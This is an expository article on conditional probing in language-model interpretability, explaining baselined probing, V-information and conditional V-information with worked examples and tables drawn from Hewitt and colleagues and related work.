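# Conditional probing: measuring what a representation adds beyond a baseline

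## Probes, baselines and usable information

Conditional probing is a technique for studying what a neural network's internal layers contain. It measures how much a layer improves a simple classifier's predictions of some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, when the classifier already has a simpler baseline input, such as the word itself. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed it for language models in *Conditional probing*. It modifies the older practice of scoring a layer and a baseline separately and subtracting one score from the other.

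### Layers and context

A language model turns each word of a text into a vector, a list of numbers, and then computes a new vector for that word at every layer. The vectors at layer zero are word embeddings, which depend only on the word itself. The layers above mix in information from the surrounding words, so their vectors are called contextual representations.

The word "record" is a verb in "they record every call" and a noun in "she broke the record". Layer zero has the same vector for both, so no classifier using that vector alone can get both tags right. At layer one, the vector can also carry information about "they" in the first sentence and "the" in the second, which is usually enough to determine the tag.

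Hewitt and colleagues worked with two models, ELMo and RoBERTa. ELMo has an embedding layer and two contextual layers, each a pair of LSTMs, which are networks that process a sentence one word at a time while updating an internal state. One LSTM in each pair reads forward and the other backward. RoBERTa has an embedding layer and twelve Transformer layers, in which every position can draw on every other at once. Contextual vectors attracted attention because they improved performance. *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), which introduced ELMo, reported that adding ELMo's vectors to existing systems improved the best known result on every task tried. It was much less clear why the vectors helped, and probes were one way to investigate this.

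### What a probe is

A probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a network's vectors while the network itself stays fixed. The name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who likened probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. Their probe is about as simple as a classifier can be. For a vector $h$ at some layer it computes

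$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the only things to learn, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one.

To probe a layer for part of speech, a researcher runs tagged text through the frozen network and saves each word's vector at that layer. The researcher then fits the probe's parameters, $W$ and $b$, on most of the words and tests the probe on the rest. A separate probe is trained for each layer.

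Two common scores for a probe are accuracy and log loss. Accuracy is the share of test words for which the probe gives the correct tag the highest probability. Log loss, also known as cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over all test words, in bits, where $p is the probability the probe gave to the correct tag. Suppose two probes both tag "record" correctly, one with probability 0.51 and the other with 0.99. Their accuracy is the same, but their losses are 0.97 and 0.01 bits. A probe that gave the correct tag a probability of only 0.01 would have a loss of 6.6 bits. Training minimises log loss, which is also the score that connects probing to information theory.

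A good score shows that a classifier can recover the property from the vectors, but not that the network uses the property. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats this limitation as a main weakness of the method, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats the point. Conditional probing addresses the more basic problem of deciding what counts as a good score, and does not help show whether the network uses the property.

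### Why a high score says little

Belinkov asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low. For English part-of-speech tagging, it would be poor. Even a simple lookup table that ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag in the training text is about 92% accurate on *Wall Street Journal* text, according to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). Human annotators and the best systems reach about 97%, so context adds only about five percentage points on this measure.

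The table does this well even though ambiguity is common. Jurafsky and Martin count only 14% of the distinct words in the *Journal* corpus as ambiguous, but those words make up 55% of the running text. ("Back" alone can take six different tags.) Hewitt and colleagues' statement that ambiguity is relatively rare is therefore true of the vocabulary but not of the text. Most ambiguous words take one tag far more often than any other, and only about one word in twelve in the text has a tag other than its usual one.

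So a probe on a deep layer could score 92% by recovering only the word's identity. Everything the probe uses may already have been present in layer zero.

### Subtracting a baseline

The usual remedy is to train a second probe on something simpler and report the difference. Write $R$ for the representation under study, $B$ for the baseline, and Perf for the score of a probe on held-out words. Hewitt and colleagues name the difference baselined probing performance:

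$$\mathrm{Perf}(R) - \mathrm{Perf}(B).$$

The baseline is often the word embedding. It can also be the same network with its initial random weights, which separates what the network learned in training from what its architecture provides.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tried both. They trained LSTMs on four objectives (language modelling, translation, predicting a neighbouring sentence, and reproducing the input), froze them, and trained probes with one hidden layer on part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 tags, and supertagging, which has 1,327 labels describing how each word combines with its neighbours in a parse. Supertags are much harder to predict from the word alone than part-of-speech tags are. They also repeated the experiment, training the probes on only 1% of the tagged sentences. The table gives accuracies in per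 cent; where there are two figures, they come from different random initialisations.

| What the prediction is based on | Part of speech, all probe data | Part of speech, 1% | Supertags, all probe data | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word's most frequent tag | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained network, layer zero | 90.1–90.2 | 79.1–79.5 | 71.5–71.6 | 58.8–59.3 |
| Untrained network, first LSTM layer | 93.7–93.8 | 74.5 | 85.3–85.4 | 60.9–62.0 |
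| Best trained language model | 97.0 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

Zhang and Bowman's lookup table does a little worse than Jurafsky and Martin's, probably because it limits the vocabulary to 50,000 words and lumps all others together. Layer zero must match the lookup table closely, and it does so almost exactly, because a probe on a vector that depends only on the word can do no better than learn each word's usual tag. It doesn't matter that the vectors are random, since trained and untrained embeddings did equally well with the full probe data.

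The untrained LSTM in the third row does surprisingly well, beating the lookup table by almost four points on part of speech and about fourteen on supertags. The best language model's lead on part of speech is 7.1 points over the lookup table but only 3.2 over the untrained network. Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that a random LSTM still mixes information about neighbouring words into each vector, and a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tag. They tested this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from a single vector, and untrained networks beat every trained one. The explanation also fits the results for 1% of the data, where the probe can no longer memorise these combinations and the untrained LSTM falls below the lookup table.

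A more recent paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), uses many untrained networks as the baseline instead of one. The researchers fitted part-of-speech probes to every layer of BERT, a Transformer model similar to RoBERTa, and of 100 copies of BERT with fresh random weights. All of BERT's layers did far better than random guessing, but only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies, and by much smaller margins. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, because much of it is available from the token embeddings and survives passing through random layers.

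A random network is not always the stricter baseline. The same researchers probed the language model Pythia-160m for the latitude and longitude of places from their names, this time randomising only the Transformer layers and keeping the trained embeddings. A linear probe explained about 45% of the variance in location from the embeddings (layer zero), but only about 38% after the random layers, so the embeddings were the stricter baseline. The random network was stricter with Zhang and Bowman's full data, and the embeddings were stricter with 1% of their part-of-speech data. A reported gain of three or seven points from a layer is therefore hard to interpret unless the baseline is specified.

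Subtracting a baseline's accuracy from the probe's remains current practice. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the peak accuracy of a probe minus that of the strongest baseline, for questions such as whether a model's answer will be correct. Its baselines include always guessing the most common outcome and a classifier given only the words of the prompt. *Excess Separability* (2026) studies how to detect whether a model has seen test questions in training, and it likewise treats probe accuracy as meaningful only relative to a declared control. Control tasks, a kind of control that trains the probe on meaningless labels, are a separate line of work.

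### Entropy and mutual information

To say what such differences measure, one needs a definition of information. The standard one is Claude Shannon's. The entropy of a label $Y$ is the uncertainty about it, in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

If "record" is a noun three times in four, the entropy of its tag is 0.81 bits. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $X$ is available, and the mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

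$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

If the sentence always settles whether "record" is a noun, then the sentence carries the full 0.81 bits about the tag.

It seems natural to say that a probe estimates the mutual information between a layer and a property, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) takes exactly that position. It leads somewhere awkward. A theorem known as the data processing inequality states that no computation on $X$ can increase its mutual information with $Y$: for any function $t$,

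$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

Each layer is a function of the input sentence, so it cannot carry more information about parts of speech than the raw text. If different sentences always get different vectors, which is a mild assumption, the representations in BERT and ELMo contain exactly as much information about syntax as the raw text. The 2020 paper accepts this conclusion and doubts whether probing representations for linguistic properties is well grounded at all.

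Hewitt and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same theorem. They argue that mutual information is the wrong quantity to estimate. Suppose each distinct sentence gets its own arbitrary serial number. That number has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's representation does, but nobody would want to build a tagger on it.

Alain and Bengio had earlier observed the difference between the two notions in image classifiers. Information about what a picture shows can only stay level or fall from layer to layer, but their linear probes got better with depth because the layers were putting that information into a form a linear classifier could use. In ResNet-50, a network of stacked blocks, the probe's error in naming the object fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Part of that drop may have occurred because the later blocks gave the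 probe more numbers. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six middle blocks that have the same number of channels.

### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned that observation into a definition. Shannon's quantities assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues instead fix a set $V$ of predictors that the observer may use, the predictive family. It might contain all linear classifiers, or all networks of a certain shape. Each predictor $f$ in the family takes an input $x$ and returns a probability distribution $f[x]$ over the labels. The V-entropy of $Y$ given $X$ is the lowest expected log loss that any member of the family achieves:

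$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big].$$

(The infimum, written inf, is the minimum, or the value that the losses approach if no single predictor attains it.) $H_V(Y)$ is the same quantity when the predictor gets no input. V-information is the drop:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

The family must satisfy a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a predictor in the family can output a given distribution, the family must also contain a predictor that outputs that distribution regardless of the input. Linear classifiers meet this condition because setting their weights to zero makes their output constant. The condition guarantees that V-information is never negative, since a predictor can always ignore an input that does not help. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, V-information is zero. If $V$ contains every possible function, the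 definitions reduce to Shannon's, so mutual information is the special case in which the observer has no limits.

With a limited family, the data processing inequality can fail. For example, let $X$ be two independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let $Y$ record whether they differ. The flips determine $Y$, so the mutual information is one bit. But a linear classifier given the two flips can do no better than assign each answer a probability of one half. Its best log loss is one bit, the same as with no input, so the V-information is zero. Now let a network layer compute one extra number, the product of the flips. Given the flips and their product, a linear classifier can predict $Y$ with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. The layer has raised the V-information from zero to one bit without adding any information that was not in the input.

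Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other. But the encrypted version is useless to any practical reader, so decrypting it creates usable information. On this view, a language model does something similar on a smaller scale when it represents a sentence in a way that lets a linear probe extract its grammar.

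Unlike mutual information, $I_V(X \to Y)$ has a direction, marked by the arrow, because predicting $Y$ from $X$ can be easy when the reverse is hard. It also depends on the family of predictors, $V$. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of a representation that encodes a property in a highly non-linear way, which can have high mutual information with the property but little V-information for linear predictors. This dependence leaves the measure open to the objection that its result is an artefact of the chosen probe. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores the property, to be made for reasons outside the theory, and they deliberately do not argue for any one family. That seems right, but a figure in bits is then incomplete without the name of the family.

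Probing fits the definition closely. Training a probe searches $V$ for the predictor with the lowest log loss, and scoring it on held-out words estimates the expectation, so a probe's test log loss, unlike its accuracy, estimates $H_V(Y \mid R)$. The quality of the estimate also depends on how close training gets to the best predictor in the family, because V-entropy is defined by that predictor, however many examples it would take to find it. Zhang and Bowman's probes trained on 1% of the data were plainly some way from it. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks as the data grow, and that simpler families have tighter guarantees.

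If Perf is now the negative of log loss, baselined probing has an exact meaning. The term $H_V(Y)$ appears in both V-informations and cancels, so that

$$\mathrm{Perf}(R) - \mathrm{Perf}(B) \;\approx\; H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid R) \;=\; I_V(R \to Y) - I_V(B \to Y).$$

Subtraction compares two totals, and the difference can be negative even though neither total can. Hewitt and colleagues begin from a case in which a negative result would mislead. A layer could perfectly identify the tags of words with an unusual tag, such as "record" as a verb, but contain no information about the tags that the word alone would settle. A probe on this layer does badly on most of the text, while a probe on the embeddings (layer zero) gets about nine words in ten right. Subtraction therefore ranks the layer below the embeddings, although the layer supplies exactly the information they lack. Conditional V-information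 measures how much a layer would help a predictor that already had the word, which cannot be determined from the difference between the two totals.

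## The definition of conditional V-information

Xu and colleagues defined V-information for predictors with a single input. To measure what a layer $R$ adds to a baseline $B$, we need predictors that accept both, and a way to express how well the same predictors do with $B$ alone. Hewitt and colleagues extend the definition to any number of inputs in an appendix to *Conditional probing*, but two are enough to show how it works.

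### Predictors with two inputs

Each predictor $f$ in the family $V$ now takes a pair of values, $b$ and $r$, and returns a distribution $f[b,r]$ over the labels. A linear probe, for example, computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_B\,b + W_R\,r + c),$$

which is just an ordinary linear probe on the two vectors joined end to end. When the predictor gets both inputs, the V-entropy has the same form as before:

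$$H_V(Y \mid B,R) = \inf_{f \in V} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[B,R](Y)\big].$$

$H_V(Y \mid B)$ is harder to define, because $f$ still needs a value for $r$. Xu and colleagues had the same difficulty with $H_V(Y)$, where the predictor gets no input. They solved it by adding a null value $\varnothing$ to the possible inputs. This value lies outside the range of $X$ and represents the absence of $X$, and every predictor must have an output for it.

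The null value becomes clumsy with more inputs, because each input can be present or null and the theory requires separate conditions for the combinations. Two inputs give four combinations, and ten give 1,024. The null value is also somewhat artificial, since a real classifier takes vectors and $\varnothing$ is not a vector.

Hewitt and colleagues therefore drop it. In place of the missing input they put a constant $\bar r$, an ordinary value such as the zero vector, which stays the same for every example:

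$$H_V(Y \mid B) = \inf_{f \in V} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[B,\bar r](Y)\big].$$

The constant never varies, so it cannot help distinguish one label from another. In $H_V(Y)$, both inputs are constants. Hewitt and colleagues prove that, for a single input, their definition gives the same V-entropies as the one that uses a null value.

Conditional V-information is then the difference

$$I_V(R \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B,R).$$

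Conditional $V$-information measures, in bits, how much the lowest attainable log loss for predicting $Y$ falls when predictors in $V$ that already have the baseline $B$ also get the representation $R$. It equals Shannon's conditional mutual information $I(R;Y \mid B)$ if $V$ contains every possible function.

The formula can also be applied to inputs other than the layers of a network. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) uses it to test datasets, with a whole text as $R$ and some feature of that text, such as its length, as $B$. The formula then measures how much information a model can use from the text beyond that feature.

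### The option to ignore an input

The definition would be worthless if the answer depended on the choice of $\bar r$. Optional ignorance, the condition that Xu and colleagues placed on one-input families, prevents this once it covers several inputs. In the two-input form, for every predictor $f$ in $V$ and every fixed value $\bar r$, the family must also contain a predictor $f'$ such that

$$f'[b,r] = f[b,\bar r] \quad \text{for all } b \text{ and } r.$$

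For any predictor and any fixed value $\bar r$ of $R$, there must be another predictor that ignores $R$ and always gives the output the first gives when $R = \bar r$. The same must hold for $B$, and for $R$ and $B$ together. For a linear probe, we can construct the second predictor by adding the constant $W_R\,\bar r$ to $c$ and then setting $W_R$ to zero. In a network with hidden layers, the same change to the first layer works.

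Suppose one researcher uses the constant $\bar r$ and another uses $\bar r'$. For any $f$ the first researcher might pick, $f'$ makes the same predictions with $\bar r'$ in the empty place. Every loss attainable with one constant is therefore attainable with the other, so $H_V(Y \mid B)$ is the same for both.

Some families fail the condition. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a multilayer network whose first linear transformation is frozen at random weights. It mixes the inputs, so the later weights cannot discard one and keep the other. For example, let $B$ and $R$ be independent fair bits, let $Y$ equal $B$, and let the frozen layer pass only the sum $b + r$ to a logistic regression, a linear classifier for two labels. With $R$ held at 0, the sum is just $B$, and the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero. With the real $R$, the sum is 1 half the time, and $Y$ is then equally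 likely to be 0 or 1. Adding $R$ therefore raises the best loss to 0.5 bits, and the conditional V-information would be $-0.5$ bits.

This case also shows that the order of the quantifiers matters. The formula printed in *Conditional probing* allows a different $f'$ for each value of $b$. The sum-only family satisfies this weaker condition because it contains every constant predictor, and a constant predictor is enough for any single value of $b$. But the paper's explanation in words and its proof that the measure cannot be negative both require one $f'$ that works for all values of $b$, as in the version above.

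### Properties

**Conditional V-information is never negative.** For any predictor $f$ that receives $\bar r$ in place of $R$, optional ignorance guarantees an $f'$ that makes the same predictions when it receives the real $R$. Any loss attainable without $R$ is therefore attainable with it, so $H_V(Y \mid B,R) \le H_V(Y \mid B)$.

The proof is about the best predictors in the family, which training may not find. Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes to label named entities, such as people and places, from RoBERTa's vectors. A probe on layer 8 alone had a loss of 0.168 bits, and a probe on layers 0 and 8 together had a slightly higher loss of 0.171 bits. Zhang and colleagues allow for such errors by counting an estimate as positive only if it exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.01 bits.

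The information that $R$ can add also has an upper limit of $H_V(Y \mid B)$, the baseline's loss, because log loss on a discrete label cannot fall below zero. For RoBERTa, a linear probe on layer zero had a loss of 0.34 bits on a set of 17 part-of-speech tags and 1.47 bits on dependency labels, which name a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on. The most a deeper layer can add is therefore over four times as large for dependency labels as for part-of-speech tags, and a comparison of raw bits between the two should account for that.

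**An input $R$ that is independent of the pair $(B,Y)$ adds nothing**, meaning $I_V(R \to Y \mid B) = 0$. The pair has the same distribution whatever value $R$ takes, so the overall loss of any predictor $f$ that uses $R$ is an average of its losses at the separate values of $R$. At least one value, $r^*$, has a loss no higher than this average, so a predictor with $R$ fixed at $r^*$ does at least as well as $f$ without using $R$.

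The condition has to be that $R$ is independent of the pair $(Y, B)$, because $R$ can be independent of $Y$ and of $B$ separately and still be very useful, as the exclusive-or example below shows.

**A larger family never has a higher V-entropy.** If $V$ contains every predictor in a smaller family $U$, then $H_V(Y \mid B) \le H_U(Y \mid B)$, because the best predictor in $U$ is also available in $V$. The same is true of $H_V(Y \mid B,R)$. The conditional V-information is the difference between these two entropies, so it can rise or fall as the family grows. A more powerful probe can shrink this difference by predicting $Y$ better from $B$ alone, or widen it by predicting $Y$ better from $B$ and $R$ together. Both happen in the examples below.

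**The total splits into a baseline part and an added part.** Hewitt and colleagues do not list this chain rule among their properties, but it follows in one line if we subtract and add $H_V(Y \mid B)$:

$$\begin{aligned} I_V(B,R \to Y) &= H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid B,R) \\ &= \big[H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid B)\big] + \big[H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B,R)\big] \\ &= I_V(B \to Y) + I_V(R \to Y \mid B). \end{aligned}$$

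The cancellation works only if both brackets use the same family. If a researcher probed $B$ with a linear classifier and the pair with a multilayer network, the difference would include any gain from the stronger probe as well as what $R$ adds.

The total also equals $I_V(R \to Y) + I_V(B \to Y \mid R)$, so it does not depend on the order of $B$ and $R$, but the order can change how much of the total is attributed to each input.

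### A function of the baseline that still adds information

In Shannon's theory, $R$ adds nothing to $B$ if $R$ is a function of $B$, since anyone who has $B$ could compute $R$. With a restricted family of predictors, such an $R$ can still add information, because the predictors may not be able to compute it from $B$.

Let $x$ take the values $-1$, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let $Y$ be 1 if $x$ is nonzero and 0 otherwise. The baseline is $B = x$, the representation is $R = x^2$, and $V$ is logistic regression. Its predictors give $Y = 1$ the probability

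$$\sigma(w_1 b + w_2 r + c), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

$Y$ is 1 two times in three, so its entropy is

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

The baseline alone does not help predict $Y$. A good predictor would need a high probability at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ and a low one in the middle, but $\sigma(w_1 x + c)$ is monotonic in $x$. The weights $w_1$ and $-w_1$ have the same expected loss, because $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely and have the same label. Log loss is convex in the weights, so the midpoint, $w_1 = 0$, does at least as well as either. The best predictor therefore gives $Y = 1$ a probability of two thirds for every $x$. The loss is 0.918 bits with or without $x$, so $I_V(B \to Y) = 0$.

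Now add $R$, which is 0 when $x$ is 0 and 1 otherwise. Set $w_1 = 0$, $w_2 = 2k$ and $c = -k$ for a positive number $k$. The correct label then gets probability $\sigma(k)$ in all three cases. The loss is about 0.01 bits at $k = 5$ and approaches zero as $k$ grows. The infimum is zero, although no single predictor attains it, and therefore

$$I_V(R \to Y \mid B) \approx 0.918 - 0 = 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

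The Shannon quantity $I(R;Y \mid B)$ is zero because $x$ already determines $Y$. This is the same effect as in Xu and colleagues' decryption example, except that here the predictor also keeps the encrypted text.

The result depends on the probe. One hidden layer can compute the absolute value of $x$, which also determines $Y$, so a multilayer probe needs only $B$ and gains nothing from $R$. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines functional similarity relative to the probe in this way. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither has any conditional V-information given the other, so $x$ and $x^2$ are similar for this task with a multilayer probe but not with a linear one.

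Conditional V-information also depends on how the baseline is encoded. Suppose $B$ has one coordinate for each value of $x$, so that $-1$ becomes $(1,0,0)$, 0 becomes $(0,1,0)$ and 1 becomes $(0,0,1)$. A logistic regression can then give each value its own probability, so $R$ adds nothing. In general, a function of $B$ adds nothing when the predictors can already extract all the Shannon information in $B$ about the label. With linear probes, a linear function of $B$ also adds nothing, because the probe can absorb it into $W_B$. The simplest example is a second copy of the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues' part-of-speech probe had a loss of 0.336 bits on layer zero alone and 0.335 bits on two copies of layer zero.

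Hewitt and colleagues describe their findings as concerning information that is *not available* in layer zero, and they note that availability is relative to $V$. Because their probes are linear, a layer could in principle score above zero by rearranging what its word embedding already holds, without using the rest of the sentence. Word identity with one coordinate per word is a stricter baseline in this respect, since a linear probe can learn separate tag probabilities for each word, and any further gain has to come from context.

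### Two inputs that are useless apart

The two coin flips from the earlier example of V-information show the opposite case, with one flip as $B$ and the other as $R$. The label $Y$ is again their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Given only one of the flips, $Y$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so neither flip alone helps predict it.

A linear probe gains nothing even from both bits, by the same convexity argument used for $x$. We can write the bits as $-1$ and 1 without affecting what a linear probe can do. Reversing both signs leaves $Y$ unchanged, so the weights $(w_1,w_2)$ and $(-w_1,-w_2)$ have the same loss, and by convexity their midpoint, zero weights, does at least as well. $H_V(Y \mid B)$ and $H_V(Y \mid B,R)$ are therefore both 1 bit, so the conditional V-information is 0.

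A multilayer probe needs only two hidden units. With the bits written as 0 and 1 again, one unit computes $\max(0, b-r)$ and the other $\max(0, r-b)$. Their sum is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, so the output layer can predict $Y$ with a loss as close to zero as desired. $H_V(Y \mid B)$ is still 1 bit, because no probe can predict $Y$ from $B$ alone. So $I_V(R \to Y \mid B)$ is 1 bit, while $I_V(R \to Y)$ is 0.

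Linear probes can produce a similar result when one input cancels noise in the other. Let the label $Y$ and the noise $N$ be independent fair bits, and let the baseline be $B = Y + N$ and the representation be $R = N$. $R$ is independent of $Y$, so it cannot help predict $Y$ by itself. From $B$ alone, a linear probe can reduce the loss to 0.5 bits, because both labels are equally likely when $B = 1$. With both inputs, it can subtract $R$ from $B$ and recover $Y$ exactly. The conditional V-information of $R$ is therefore 0.5 bits.

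The table collects the values for all these cases, in bits.

| Example and probe | $B$ alone | $R$ alone | $R$ given $B$ | $B$ given $R$ | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $x^2$, linear | 0 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 | 0.918 |
| $x$ and $x^2$, multilayer | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 | 0 | 0.918 |
| Exclusive-or, linear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or, multilayer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy label and noise, linear | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

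### Where the bit belongs

In the exclusive-or example, a multilayer probe gains one bit from $R$. Whether that bit counts as information "in" $R$ depends partly on what we mean by "in". The meaning matters because probing papers routinely conclude that a layer contains or encodes a property.

Information theorists call this kind of information synergy. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, divide the mutual information between a target and a pair of sources into four parts: what the sources share, what is unique to each of them, and the synergy, which is available only from the two together. The mutual information of $B$ alone consists of the shared part and the part unique to $B$. Taking that away from the total leaves

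$$I(R;Y \mid B) = \text{unique to } R + \text{synergy}.$$

Conditioning removes the overlap between $R$ and $B$, as it should, but what remains combines unique information, which $R$ has and $B$ lacks, with synergistic information, which is available only from $R$ and $B$ together. *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025) gives an example with both. Each of two sources consists of two fair bits, and all four bits are independent. The target consists of the first bit of each source and the exclusive-or of their second bits. One source alone provides one bit of information about the target. Given the other source, it provides two bits, a unique one from its first bit and a synergistic one from the exclusive-or.

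One good reason not to place the synergistic bit in $R$ is that someone with only $R$ could do no better than guess the label. Another is that $R$ and $B$ are symmetric, so any argument that places the bit in $R$ also places it in $B$, and the two inputs would then contain two bits about a one-bit label. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) accordingly treats synergy as part of the joint information and not as part of either source's own information.

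Hewitt argues for the other side from the purpose of probing. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, a blog post about the 2021 paper, he writes that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". One of his examples is an imaginary box that takes a logical formula and returns values for its variables. The box returns values that make the formula true if any exist, and values that fail otherwise. To Hewitt, the box clearly has knowledge of which formulas can be made true. But its output is of little use without the formula. Given both, someone can quickly check whether the values make the formula true, whereas finding such values without the box may take exponentially long. By Hewitt's standard, information can count as knowledge even if it is usable only together with the baseline, and in a language model the word is always available to combine with the layer.

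Both arguments seem right, but about different claims. Hewitt's supports the claim that $R$ makes $Y$ easier to predict for someone who has $B$, which is what the definition measures. It does not show that the bit is located in $R$. The exclusive-or example is also a cipher in which $Y$ is a one-bit message, $B$ is a random key, and $R$ is the encrypted message. $B$ and $R$ could exchange roles without changing the mathematics, even though it is natural to think of the message as being in $R$. It is therefore accurate to say that $R$ adds one bit given $B$, but not that $R$ contains one bit about $Y$.

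A researcher can check for synergy by also probing $R$ alone, though the result is not always conclusive. As Bertschinger and colleagues point out, the mutual informations give only three equations for the four parts, so they do not determine the split without a further definition. But if $R$ alone has no information about $Y$, the shared part and the part unique to $R$ are both zero, and everything $R$ adds is synergy. These results are about Shannon information. They are only a guide for a restricted family, since in the table $x^2$ goes from wholly redundant to wholly new when the probe changes from multilayer to linear.

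Something close to exclusive-or could occur in a language model if a layer stored only whether a word has its usual part of speech in the current sentence. In a simple case, the only tags are noun and verb, half the words are usually nouns and half usually verbs, and one occurrence in twelve is unusual, whatever the word. The baseline is the word's usual tag, which leaves 0.41 bits of uncertainty about its actual tag. Adding the layer's flag removes all of it, because a flagged word that is usually a noun must be a verb, and vice versa. The flag alone doesn't help predict the tag, since flagged words are as likely to be nouns as verbs. A linear probe with both inputs also gains nothing, because the flag would have to push the prediction towards "verb" for some words and towards "noun" for others, and a linear probe has only one weight for it. A multilayer probe gains the full 0.41 bits. A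 linear probe can therefore give a conditional V-information of zero even when the layer resolves every ambiguous word.

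## Why subtracting a baseline and conditioning on it can rank layers differently

Baselined probing and conditional probing both start from the loss of a probe on the baseline. In terms of V-entropies, the scores are

$$\begin{aligned} \text{baselined:} \quad & H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid R), \\ \text{conditional:} \quad & H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B,R). \end{aligned}$$

Only the last term differs. All the entropies are defined over the same family of two-input probes, so a probe on $R$ alone receives a constant in place of $B$.

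The baseline's loss, $H_V(Y \mid B)$, is the same for every layer, so subtracting it shifts every layer's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Baselined probing therefore ranks layers by $H_V(Y \mid R)$, the raw probe loss. Conditional probing ranks them by $H_V(Y \mid B,R)$, which can give a different order.

### The gap between the scores

If we subtract the baselined score from the conditional one, the baseline's loss cancels:

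$$\begin{aligned} &\big[H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B,R)\big] - \big[H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid R)\big] \\ &\quad = H_V(Y \mid R) - H_V(Y \mid B,R) = I_V(B \to Y \mid R). \end{aligned}$$

By definition, the conditional score exceeds the baseline-subtracted score by exactly the amount that the baseline would add to a predictor that already has the layer. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives the corresponding result for numerical targets, where the score is $R^2$, the share of variance that a probe explains.

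When the score is accuracy, the gap between the two measures is the accuracy of a probe on both inputs minus the accuracy of a probe on the layer alone. Hewitt gives numbers for the earlier case of a layer that encodes only the unusual tags. A probe on the word embeddings tags 75% of the words correctly, a probe on the layer 25%, and a probe on both 100%. Subtraction gives the layer −50 points and conditioning gives it +25, so the gap is 75 points.

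Since V-information is never negative, the conditional score is at least as high as the baselined score, apart from estimation error. A positive baselined score therefore shows that the layer adds something to the baseline for the chosen family. The layer may still add something when the baselined score is zero or negative.

In *How Much is Left?* (2026), researchers trained a probe at every layer of the language model Qwen3-4B to predict how many tokens of the model's answer were still to come. The error was high in the early layers and levelled off at about 80 tokens in the upper third. Because the probe at layer zero did poorly, they concluded that the signal was not a property of the current token alone. Conditioning on layer zero could only have strengthened that conclusion, though it might have changed which layer ranked highest.

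For two layers $R_1$ and $R_2$, the difference between their conditional scores is the difference between their baselined scores plus the difference between their gaps. The order reverses only if the layer with the lower baselined score has the larger gap, and the gaps differ by more than the baselined scores do.

### Two layers that change places

Let $a$ and $c$ be independent fair bits, let the label $Y$ be the pair $(a,c)$, and let the baseline be $B = a$. The family $V$ contains every lookup table from inputs to distributions over the four labels. On these inputs, $V$ does not restrict the predictions, so the V-entropies are ordinary Shannon entropies.

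Layer 1 holds $a$ and a noisy copy of $c$, which is wrong with probability 0.11. Layer 2 holds $c$ exactly and nothing about $a$.

The baseline determines $a$ and leaves $c$ open, so $H_V(Y \mid B)$ is 1 bit. Layer 1 also determines $a$, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether its copy of $c$ is wrong:

$$-0.11\log_2 0.11 - 0.89\log_2 0.89 \approx 0.50 \text{ bits}.$$

Adding the baseline to layer 1 changes nothing, because $a$ is already there. Layer 2 alone leaves $a$ open, at a cost of 1 bit, and adding the baseline removes that bit too. In bits, the results are:

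| | Loss, layer alone | Loss, layer and baseline | Baselined score | Conditional score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

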